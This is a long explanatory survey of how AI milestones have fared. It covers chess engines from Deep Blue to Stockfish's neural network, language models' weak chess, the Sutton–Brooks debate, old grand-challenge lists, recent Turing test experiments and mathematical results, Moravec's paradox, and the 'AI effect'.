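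Doggers collected reactions for Chess.com in *AlphaZero Chess*. Most of the grandmasters were amazed. Tord Romstad, an original developer of Stockfish, thought the score meant little. Both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its rules for spending extra time at critical moments. It also had too little memory for storing positions, and its version was a year old. Romstad expected far more draws under normal conditions, and called the claim that AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish after four hours of learning "highly misleading" because of the hardware involved. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had used a supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like a laptop.

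DeepMind answered most of these objections with a new match of 1,000 games. Each side had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book.

Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72 to 84 per cent. AlphaZero's scores correspond to a lead of about 100 rating points in the first match and about 50 in the second. The unusual conditions of the first match probably exaggerated its advantage but did not create it. Nakamura's objection was weaker, because AlphaZero needed thousands of chips only for training. It played on one machine with four of them, each roughly comparable to an expensive graphics card. It searched about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and still won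 with only a tenth of Stockfish's time.

### What Stockfish's developers did next

AlphaZero's victory did not immediately make hand-designed evaluation obsolete. The Stockfish team estimated that version 11, released in January 2020, was 150 rating points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. That gain was larger than AlphaZero's lead, though it was measured against other chess programs and may not carry over exactly to a match with AlphaZero.

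DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so the best test of its method came from Leela Chess Zero, which volunteers built on the same principles, using their own computers to generate the training games. Romstad had suggested in 2017 that such a project might work. From early 2019 Stockfish and Leela alternated as winners of the Top Chess Engine Championship. In the final of mid-2020, Stockfish beat Leela by 23 wins to 16 with 61 draws, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish's hand-designed evaluation was therefore still competitive with learning from self-play 23 years after Deep Blue.

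It fell behind that August, when Stockfish's developers added a neural network of their own. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports 60,000 fast test games in which the version with the network beat the version with the old evaluation 24,193 times and lost 8,543 times, a lead of more than 90 Elo points.

The network was small and fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. Each combination of piece and square has its own list of numbers, and the first layer essentially adds together the lists for the pieces on the board. When a knight moves from g1 to f3, the program subtracts the list for a knight on g1 and adds the one for a knight on f3, without recalculating the rest. The design came from shogi programmers, so this method too had moved from one game to another.

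In 2023 the developers removed the old evaluation, which made up about a quarter of the code. They wrote in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* that it was probably the best of its kind but "has become unimportant for the engine's strength". They had kept it partly because they hoped to get ideas from it for new network inputs, but they never did.

Human ideas about chess later returned to Stockfish as inputs to its network. In January 2026 the developers gave the network direct information about which pieces were under threat. Version 19, released that September, added information about pairs of pawns. The developers chose these inputs, but the network learned how much each one mattered. Deep Blue's designers had to set most such weights by hand.

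The network also learns from Leela. For version 19, the Stockfish team had a strong Leela network evaluate hundreds of billions of training positions. Stockfish thus combines evaluation derived from self-play with alpha-beta search and chess-specific rules for skipping or extending lines. It has won every season of the championship since mid-2020, and after adopting the network it beat Leela in nine of those finals, by between 4 and 17 games. These results suggest that the best search for chess is still one that people have adapted to chess, but they don't show that human knowledge beats learning, because Stockfish depends on Leela's evaluations.

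### Can a network play without searching?

Deep Blue, AlphaZero and Stockfish all use search. Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) that neural networks should not get all the credit for AlphaGo, because it also relied on older techniques such as tree search. He distinguished AlphaGo from systems that simply learn a function from examples, such as one that maps an image directly to a label. It was an open question whether a function for playing Go well could be small enough to learn this way.

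General methods are now largely enough to play chess well. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, on positions from 10 million games. The chess engine Stockfish 16 had scored the legal moves in each position, which gave about 15 billion examples. Without looking ahead at all, the largest network, with 270 million weights, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It could not have memorised the answers, because most chess games soon reach a position nobody has played before.

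The network's skill still came from search, since Stockfish had searched to produce the scores used to train it. The network did not copy Stockfish perfectly. Its architecture is very general, but Stockfish, a program made for chess, supplied the enormous amount of chess knowledge in the training examples.

### How well do language models play?

General language models play chess much worse than any of these programs, although they do very well on tests of mathematics and programming. In the autumn of 2025, *ChessArena* (2025) ranked every language model it tested below Maia-1100, a network trained to imitate amateurs rated about 1100. The best model in *LLM CHESS* (2025) reached a rating of 758, about the level of an average online player. Models that write out their reasoning before they move were clearly better than the others.

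Many of the mistakes language models make in chess are illegal moves. A chess program keeps an exact record of the board, but a language model has to work out from text where every piece stands. In *ChessArena*, one small model trained for chess made illegal moves 31 per cent of the time without a list of the legal moves, and 0.2 per cent of the time with one. Some failures have even less to do with chess. Without the list, half of the replies from OpenAI's o3 were in the wrong format.

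*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested models, including GPT-5, on positions ranging from ones that probably appeared in their training text to increasingly unusual ones. The models played steadily worse as the positions became less familiar, even when the researchers ignored illegal moves. Leela made no illegal moves in any position.

Newer language models play chess better than earlier ones. Chessdom reported that o3 won an exhibition tournament in August 2025 in which language models could use no tools. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reported that by early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings on the same platform, well ahead of the previous Gemini models. But in July 2026 ChessBench (2026), a site that tests how well models keep track of the board, still rated language models' play at novice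 level. On its scale, a person who knows the rules scores about 1, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.89 and Claude Fable 5 0.76. Models released since then may be better.

This is nearly the reverse of what Hofstadter expected in 1979. The programs that can discuss poetry are the ones that play chess badly.

A language model can also be combined with a chess program. In October 2026 researchers at Princeton released Queen, which connects a network from Leela to a small language model that picks a move and explains it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) gives Queen's rating as 2697. The Leela network alone had a rating of 2987, and the language model alone had a rating of 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Queen is thus rated 290 points below the Leela network, but it can give reasons for its moves, an ability McDermott had noticed was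 missing from Deep Blue.

### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods win in the end. He wrote that researchers usually plan as if the amount of computation available to them were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But computation keeps getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after ten years. Sutton thought search and learning were the two methods that could use any amount of computation. In his account, built-in knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off and a method that relies on computation overtakes it. He called the lesson bitter because researchers enjoy building in what they know.

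Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech and vision. Speech and vision fit his argument well, since networks that learned from examples replaced hand-designed parts and made fewer errors. Question answering, which Sutton did not discuss, fits too, because language models have none of Watson's hand-written scorers but can answer far more kinds of question.

Deep Blue is a poor example of general methods beating human knowledge. Sutton treated its victory as a defeat for researchers who relied on human understanding of chess, and conceded that learning had played little part in it. But the machine relied on an evaluation function that grandmasters had spent months improving. Its victory shows that massive search was necessary in 1997, but doesn't show that search could have won without human knowledge. Later chess programs support Sutton better, because hand-designed evaluation eventually became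 unnecessary.

### Brooks's reply

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who had challenged speech researchers to abandon hidden Markov models, published an answer, *A Better Lesson*, a week later. He argued that the human contribution had moved rather than disappeared, because people design a network's architecture, choose how to train it and label its examples.

Convolution was Brooks's main example. The network uses the same filter at every position, so it has to learn to detect an edge only once. If each of 50,000 positions had its own filter of nine numbers, the network would have to learn 450,000 numbers and would need examples of edges at every position. The designers used a shared filter because they knew that objects can appear anywhere in a picture.

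Brooks also thought networks made mistakes because they lacked knowledge that people have. A network for self-driving cars had mistaken a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. People do not make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in different kinds of light. More training examples might solve the problem, but Brooks thought choosing and labelling them was "just as much building knowledge in" as programming the network to recognise colours.

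The table supports Brooks's claim that people still contribute a great deal, but not the claim that the contributions are equivalent. Someone who designs a feature by hand needs at least a theory of what distinguishes one object from another, and that theory limits the program. People can label a photograph "dog" without knowing how they recognise dogs, so labels allowed researchers to solve a problem they did not understand. AlphaZero did not even need labels, because the rules determined who had won.

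Built-in design can also matter less with more data. In 2020 researchers at Google trained transformers to recognise images without convolution. These did worse than convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet's photographs, but better after training on about 300 million images. Sutton could cite the result from the larger dataset, while Brooks could cite the ImageNet result because few people have 300 million labelled images.

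Brooks was also concerned about the resources that computation requires. Computer chips were improving more slowly, and only very large companies could afford to train some networks. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Brooks concluded that researchers should compare everything each approach requires, including human effort and energy. Companies have since spent far more on computation, but its cost has still influenced which methods people can use. Stockfish's network became popular partly because it ran on computers that chess players already owned.

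Sutton's claim is hard to refute because it is about the long run and has no date. Stockfish has beaten Leela for six years, but that might only mean that not enough time has passed. A commenter on Brooks's essay made a more definite prediction, that the best systems would always combine designed-in knowledge with brute force, and chess still fits that prediction in 2026.

### The name "artificial general intelligence"

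Neither Sutton nor Brooks was mainly concerned with whether one system could do many tasks. Building such a system had been an aim of AI's founders, and by 2000 some researchers thought the field had lost sight of it. Well-known successes such as Deep Blue and expert systems were useless outside their own subjects.

Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were looking for a title for a collection of essays about machines with broad abilities. Goertzel had considered "Real AI", but that would have insulted other AI researchers. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". They later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. The book came out in 2007, and a yearly conference with the same name began in 2008. Supporters of the idea called programs such as Deep Blue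 "narrow AI".

Goertzel and Pennachin wanted a system that could solve many kinds of problem and learn to solve others its creators had not known about. Removing built-in knowledge is not enough to achieve this. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess with almost no human help, but it needed a new network for every other game.

The new name also implied a different kind of test. Hernández-Orallo considered both narrow and general AI legitimate, but argued that researchers should test a specialised system on its task and a general one on its abilities, including what it can learn to do. A chess rating is a good measure of Deep Blue, but it covers only one of the many tasks a general system is meant to handle, and perhaps one for which developers had specially prepared the system.

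## How well did the 2002 lists predict what would be hard?

The lists were fairly accurate about perception but much less accurate about reasoning. Gray was right that machines would learn to transcribe speech and name objects before they could understand text. Feigenbaum expected deep reasoning in a few fields to be easier than broad knowledge, but language models acquired broad knowledge first. Building robots that work with their hands, which nobody had ranked, turned out to be among the hardest problems.

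### An earlier list and its score

In his 1988 presidential address to the main American AI association, Raj Reddy set challenges for the next thirty years. *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* (Mani, 2021) reviewed the outcomes, but several of its assessments are already out of date.

| Challenge from 1988 | Mani's verdict, 2021 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World champion chess machine | Completed | Completed |
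| Mathematical discovery | Minor discoveries | Major discoveries |
| Translating telephone | Mostly done | Done for widely spoken languages |
| Accident-avoiding car | More than half the journey | In service in some cities, with far fewer serious crashes than human drivers |
| Learning by reading and by watching | Moderate progress | Reading done, watching at an early stage |
| Factory that builds copies of itself | A little progress | Little change |

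Mathematics has changed most. Mani was waiting for AI to produce a major result that no human mathematician knew, and mentioned the smaller open challenge of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025, and the major results followed in 2026.

The translating telephone was nearly complete in 2021 because phone apps could interpret between two people in the same room, though they still made mistakes with slang, metaphors and medical language. In 2025 Apple and Google added live translation to ordinary phone calls. By then, Reddy (2019) had set a stricter goal in *Grand Challenges of AI*, an error rate below 5 per cent between any two of the hundred most spoken languages. This goal covers 4,950 pairs of languages, and success between English and Spanish is little evidence of success with most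 of the others.

For cars, Reddy originally asked for an 80 to 90 per cent cut in the rate of fatal accidents. American deaths per 100 million miles fell 51 per cent, from 2.32 in 1988 to 1.13 in 2018, partly because of seat belts, airbags and less drink-driving. Yet in 2019 Reddy counted the challenge as settled in 2005, when five driverless cars finished a 132-mile off-road course. That test was much easier than the original and did not measure road deaths.

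Better evidence now comes from Waymo, whose cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver by September 2025. The company reported 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. Deaths are too rare to compare directly, since human drivers would have caused only one or two over that distance at the 2018 rate. The distance is also less than 0.01 per cent of what Americans drive in a year. About 40,000 Americans still die on the roads each year, so Lampson's goal of roughly no deaths is far away, although the main obstacle may now be replacing existing cars rather than inventing self-driving ones.

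### Gray's Turing test

Machines passed the Turing test by Gray's standard in 2025, well within the fifty years he had allowed. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges exchange text messages with a person and a program at the same time, then say after five minutes which was the person. The players, 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, completed 1,023 games, taking turns as the judge and as the person being judged.

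Some of the language models received a "persona" prompt to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Others received only some background information and an instruction to convince the judge in a Turing test that they were human. For comparison, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the percentage of games in which the judge chose the program as the human.

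| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Gray required a machine to fool the judge 30 per cent of the time. The table suggests that this was too lenient, because ELIZA won 20 of its 73 games on Prolific and would have passed with two more wins. Jones and Bergen used a stricter criterion, that judges do no better than chance. When given a persona, both models met this criterion in both groups. Without a persona, both failed even Gray's standard among the undergraduates.

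In *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) objected to the design because conversations were short, at about eight messages each, and judges had no financial reason to try hard. People also switched between roles, which may have confused them. About a quarter of judges chose ELIZA, which suggests that many were careless. In their own version, the judge and the human player both had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and both earned a bonus if the judge identified the machine. An off-the-shelf language model that passed a simple two-minute test failed this one.

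Jones and Bergen have since answered the objection about time. In 396 new fifteen-minute games, judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 per cent of the time and LLaMa 56 per cent, while ELIZA fell to 17 per cent. They have not yet tested expert judges or judges with money at stake.

Rahimov and colleagues also argued that no machine can be more human than a human, so a score well above 50 per cent means something is wrong with the experiment. Jones and Bergen replied that judges compare each player with their own idea of a person, and that real people fit this idea to different degrees. This explains how GPT-4.5 could score 73 per cent, but the result has a weakness, because judges who pick the machine that often can detect a difference and are misinterpreting it. A judge who learned to reverse every decision would be right 73 per cent of the time, so a little practice with feedback might make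 GPT-4.5 much easier to identify.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish experiment that came closer to an even split. The researchers had expected the Finnish language and culture to make imitation harder, but in 36 games the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model met the criterion set in advance, though with so few games the judges' true accuracy could be as high as two-thirds.

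Gray also thought that passing the test would require a machine to read, understand, think and write as well as a person. Five-minute conversations hardly test these abilities. Judges in Jones and Bergen's study made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a player to be human was that it did not know something. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Machines have met Gray's stated test, but evidence that they can understand and reason has to come from elsewhere.

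### Feigenbaum's test and the proofs of 2026

In Feigenbaum's challenge, a leading scientist has to tell a computer from a colleague, but the best evidence on it comes from other tests. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less each. The model got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per calculation. Several of its answers seemed wrong at first, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

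These were well-defined problems, but Feigenbaum's judge could also ask for explanations and new theories. The model might also fail his test by being too fast and accurate to pass for a physicist. Feigenbaum had foreseen that an "ultraintelligent" computer would give itself away this way.

He expected such computers to produce results beyond human reach by about 2053. In mathematics and theoretical computer science, those results arrived 27 years early. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's proof came with a computer-checked version, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic reported in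 *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) that its model found the core algorithm with no human input. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

Two more results came in the first days of December. An Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, by constructing a counterexample (*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, Matemáticas y sus fronteras blog, December 2026). An OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly (*OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, GeekRadar, December 2026).

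Feigenbaum gave computer science as an example of a field for the test, so the 3-SAT result counts directly. Pure mathematics was not among his examples, and it has an advantage over the natural sciences because a computer can check a proof, while a new theory in molecular biology may need months of experiments. The models also answered questions that people had already posed, whereas Feigenbaum hoped for new theories as well. Even so, the results fit his description of ultraintelligence better than anyone in 2002 had reason to expect by now.

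He was less accurate about how machines would succeed. Language models learned by reading, as he had hoped, but they store what they learn in numerical weights instead of a symbolic knowledge base, so his one-tenth limit on human contributions cannot be applied to them.

### Textbooks, encyclopedias and repairs

Reddy's three problems from the anniversary issue have turned out very differently. In 2019 Reddy declared the textbook problem solved because Aristo, a program from the Allen Institute for AI, had correctly answered 90.7 per cent of the questions on New York's science exam for 13- to 14-year-olds. Searching a collection of text was enough to answer 58.1 per cent correctly. Methods for reasoning about the retrieved text raised the score to 72.2 per cent, and language models accounted for the remaining gain.

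This was too generous. The questions were multiple choice, without diagrams, and some required little understanding. One asked what may cause infections, and Aristo's collection contained the sentence "Products contaminated with microorganisms may cause infection." According to Mani, the 1988 challenge had been a first-year physics textbook. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached roughly that level in March 2023, when it scored 4 out of 5 on AP Physics 2, an American exam in introductory college physics that includes written answers.

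In 2019, Reddy still considered the task of producing encyclopedia articles on demand unfinished. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski et al., 2024) describes a system that wrote articles about human genes from research papers. Specialists found them more accurate than the existing Wikipedia articles. Genes are a favourable subject because the sources are mostly reliable and rarely political. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of several hundred thousand AI-written articles. Critics found passages copied from Wikipedia and citations of unreliable sources. AI systems can now write an article on almost anything, but they are less dependable at choosing reliable sources.

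Learning to do repairs by watching a person is much further behind. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer and colleagues (2025) trained robots partly on videos of people doing chores such as sorting eggs and tidying a dresser. The videos nearly doubled the robots' performance in situations that appeared only in the videos. But this worked only if the robots had first trained on varied robot data, and the chores were far simpler than a repair.

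Longer tasks are harder still. The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge set 50 household tasks in a simulated home and provided 200 demonstrations of each, recorded by people steering the robot. The winning program scored 26 per cent, including partial credit for unfinished tasks. In January 2026 the company Figure showed a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without help. This is impressive, but a company chooses what to demonstrate. A person who has watched someone repair one tap can often repair a slightly different one, and none of these results comes close to that.

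### The scorecard

Speaking from a prepared text was among the easiest problems. In *NaturalSpeech*, Tan and colleagues (2022) compared their program's speech with a human reader's recordings and found that listeners had no significant preference.

Lampson's automatic programmer had to turn a precise specification into a program as well as a team could. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini (2026) described how 16 copies of an Anthropic model wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, for about $20,000. The compiler had about 100,000 lines and could compile the Linux operating system, but the programs it produced ran more slowly than those from a standard compiler. Lampson would accept programs ten times slower. A compiler suits his test unusually well because C has a detailed definition and thousands of existing tests. Gray's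 version, in which the machine also works out what a customer wants, is harder to judge.

Nilsson's office robot still does not exist. By 2014 robots at Carnegie Mellon University had travelled 1,000 kilometres through its buildings on errands, but they had no arms and asked passers-by to press the lift buttons. They also did not meet Nilsson's requirement that the robot be able to learn any reasonable task that came up.

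| Who | Problem | Date expected | Solved by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray | Hear as well as a native speaker | — | On telephone calls, but not when several people talk at once |
| Gray | Speak as well as a native speaker | — | Yes, from a prepared text |
| Gray | See as well as a person | — | Partly: names objects well, misreads clocks |
| Gray | World Memex | — | Mostly, for text; faster than an expert but too ready to guess |
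| Gray | Turing test | By about 2049 | Yes, in 2025 |
| Feigenbaum | Reason like an elite scientist | "Ultraintelligent" results by about 2053 | Yes in mathematics and theoretical computer science; less clear elsewhere |
| Feigenbaum | Learn a field by reading | — | Yes in effect, but without symbolic knowledge |
| Reddy | Textbook questions | — | Yes, by about 2023 |
| Reddy | Encyclopedia articles | — | Mostly |
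| Reddy | Robot repair | — | No |
| Lampson | Cars that do not kill people | — | No, though driverless cars have far fewer serious crashes |
| Lampson | Automatic programming | — | For some precisely specified programs |
| McCarthy | Human-level AI | Unpredictable | No: physical tasks are the clearest gap |
| Nilsson | Office robot | 2001–2006 | No |
| Mitchell | Learn language from the web | 2001–2006 | Yes, by about 2020 |

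The short forecasts were too optimistic, but the long ones allowed enough time. Of the two problems expected to take five to ten years, Mitchell's took more than twenty and Nilsson's is still open. Gray and Feigenbaum allowed fifty years, and machines succeeded in about half that time.

### Was the order right?

Gray expected perception to come before understanding, and on the standard tests it did. Machines caught up with people at naming objects between 2015 and 2020 and at transcribing telephone calls between 2017 and 2021, before they could handle a college physics exam. But Gray's full standard was seeing as well as a person, and by that standard understanding a textbook came first. In 2025, models that did well on college-level questions still could not read a clock reliably.

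He was wrong to expect translation to follow from understanding. Neural networks learned to translate directly from large numbers of sentences that people had already translated, and they produced useful translations years before machines passed the Turing test.

Feigenbaum's claim that depth is easier than breadth fit the AI systems of his own day better than it has fit later ones. Expert systems had depth in one subject and almost no breadth, and so did Deep Blue. Language models gained breadth first. By 2020 GPT-3 could answer quiz questions on almost any subject, but it was poor at mathematics, and models did not reach the level of research mathematicians until several years later.

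Feigenbaum's reasoning was sensible as long as people had to type in knowledge one fact at a time. He did not foresee that a neural network could learn an enormous amount by predicting text, which made broad knowledge much easier to acquire. The range of questions language models can answer is much stronger evidence of breadth than the Turing test results of 2025, in which most judges only made small talk. The models had this breadth before they could do original mathematics.

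### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. He explained this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made people extremely good at both, and they don't notice the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec concluded that it seems difficult only because people are not yet very good at it.

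Chess fits the paradox. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one of its designers had to sit at the board and move the pieces. Robot repair fits too. Speech and vision do not fit, because they are far older abilities than mathematics, yet machines mastered much of them first.

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that nobody had tested the paradox and that it depends on which tasks people consider. Tic-tac-toe is easy for both people and machines, and predicting hit songs is hard for both. Football is easy for people and hard for machines, while multiplying ten-digit numbers is the reverse. Across these four tasks, how hard a task is for people doesn't predict how hard it is for machines. But AI researchers seldom discuss tic-tac-toe, which is too easy to be interesting, or hit songs,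 which seem hopeless to predict, so they are left with football and multiplication, which fit the paradox.

The 2002 lists have the same problem. Their contributors were looking for things machines could not yet do and mostly chose things people could, so the lists cannot show how difficulty for people relates to difficulty for machines in general. They are more compatible with a weaker claim in Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), that how hard a task is for people is at best weakly related to how hard it is for AI.

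Narayanan's claim that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth was weaker. Ten months later, models were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. He also cited NP-complete problems among the tasks that will probably be hard for AI forever, but the new algorithm for 3-SAT, which is one of them, showed that a central assumption about how hard such problems are was false. The algorithm does not make 3-SAT easy, and there may still be no fast method.

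However, AI as Normal Technology also suggested that reasoning may be limited by a lack of ways to check the answers. A program can tell instantly who won a chess game, but nothing can grade millions of legal arguments that quickly. This explains the record better than evolution does. Researchers had correct transcripts for speech, labels for photographs and proof checkers for mathematics. A robot learning to repair a tap has to practise in the real world, where each attempt is slow and may break the tap.

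Narayanan warned against taking comfort from the difficulty of robotics. Vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until neural networks improved dramatically in about 2012. The main ideas behind those networks already existed when Moravec published his book.

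## Why does a milestone look smaller once it is reached?

Researchers have joked about the AI effect since about 1970 and have offered several quite different explanations for it. There is some evidence for most of these explanations, but surprisingly little evidence that people in general stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The best-known experiments on the subject measured something else, and in some recent cases people's views have shifted in the opposite direction.

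### Where the sayings come from

In *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, the quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2024) dates the earliest version of the saying to 1971. Donald Michie reported it as a remark by Bertram Raphael of the Stanford Research Institute, who called AI a collective name for problems that nobody yet knew how to solve properly by computer. On that definition, a problem stops being AI once it is solved, even if nobody changes their mind about intelligence.

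Larry Tesler, a computer scientist, made a similar remark at about the same time. Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" and named it Tesler's Theorem. In *CV*, a list of his adages and coinages, Tesler recalls the wording, decades later, as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter's version is about the name of a research field, which might drop a subject simply because it has become routine, while Tesler's is about intelligence itself. He explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

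Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, described both kinds of change in her book *Machines Who Think*. In 1979 she wrote of a "chorus of critics" who said "that's not thinking" every time somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem. The 2004 edition, quoted in Wikipedia's *AI effect*, describes an "odd paradox" in which other fields took over AI's successful programs and left AI researchers with only "the tough nuts that couldn't yet be cracked".

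The most popular version, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", has the weakest source. The earliest instance O'Toole found is from October 2011, when the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer attributed it to McCarthy, who had just died. Three well-known books repeat the attribution, but all cite the same 2012 article. McCarthy may well have said it, though he would not have been the first to have the idea. People were saying "If it's useful, it isn't AI" in May 1982 and "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" that September.

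Rodney Brooks gave a longer version of the second of those jokes in *Wired* in March 2002. Wikipedia quotes him as saying that "every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical" and people call it just a computation. But that June, Brooks (2002) wondered in *Beyond Computation* whether computation alone could describe what goes on inside living systems, because computer models of them were much less robust than the real thing.

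### Understanding how it works

Alan Turing wrote in a 1948 report that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on its properties. One person might think a machine intelligent and another might not, because the second "would have found out the rules of its behaviour". Gonçalves (2025), who quotes the report in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, thinks this is one reason Turing wanted ordinary people as judges in his test, since experts would be too ready to explain the intelligence away.

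In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA, expected that anyone who understood how the program worked would move it from the shelf for intelligent things to the shelf for curios. That seems a fair judgement of ELIZA, which mostly turned its users' own sentences into questions.

If Turing was right, people should think less of a program when they learn how it works. Two experiments with language models come close to testing this. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) asked 529 people to rate mental capacities. They rated ChatGPT higher for thinking than infants, animals and robots, but lower than adults. Reading a news story that described language models in human rather than computational terms made no difference to the ratings. In *Portraying large language models as machines, tools, or companions*, participants who watched short videos presenting the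 models as companions attributed more mental capacities to them.

The two experiments give Turing's explanation little support, but they don't test it very well. Most participants presumably knew already that ChatGPT was a computer program, and a computational description doesn't explain how it produces a particular answer. Nobody can yet give a short, complete explanation of that, whereas Deep Blue's basic method fits on a page. If understanding how a machine works removes the impression that it thinks, that impression should last longer for language models than it did for chess programs.

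### Protecting what makes people special

Tesler's explanation has been tested most directly. When AlphaGo was beating the best Go players, the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin of Stanford University noticed that people who discussed its victories often sounded defensive and turned to what AI could not yet do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), an article for Stanford's business school, describes the research this prompted.

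Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, including using logic, using language and recognising faces, and ten as distinctively human, including having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. About 200 people then rated how capable humans and AI were of each. Humans got higher ratings on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

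Of about 800 people in the main experiment, half read an article about a revolution in artificial intelligence and half read one about the remarkable qualities of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential. Further experiments tested other explanations, such as that participants had guessed what the researchers wanted. In the last experiment, just mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the effect. The five studies had 5,111 participants in total.

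With 400 people in each group, a difference of only about 0.14 standard deviations is statistically significant. The result therefore shows that people's ratings changed, but significance alone does not show that the change was large.

Santoro and Monin called their result the AI effect, but it differs from the one Tesler described. People who had just read about AI rated the traits machines seemed to lack as more essential to being human. The researchers had also expected them to rate logic and language as less essential, as they would if people protected their special status by discounting what machines can do, but they did not. Participants were also judging what is essential to being human rather than what takes intelligence. Someone can think love is essential to being human without believing that anyone needs it to play chess.

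The participants had read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin asked whether people who routinely use such models still feel threatened by advances in AI. No direct replication seems to have appeared, but a related experiment suggests the opposite effect. In *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2024) questioned the same people before and after showing them a language model's responses. Afterwards, the participants gave higher ratings to their own abilities to act and to feel, but thought these abilities less uniquely human. A 2023 preprint, *Brief exposure increases mind perception to ChatGPT*, also found that contact with a language model made people attribute more of a mind to it.

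The two findings can both be true, because people may come to value feelings more as part of being human while becoming less sure that only humans have them. But the second finding is hard to explain if people's main reaction to a capable machine is to defend their uniqueness.

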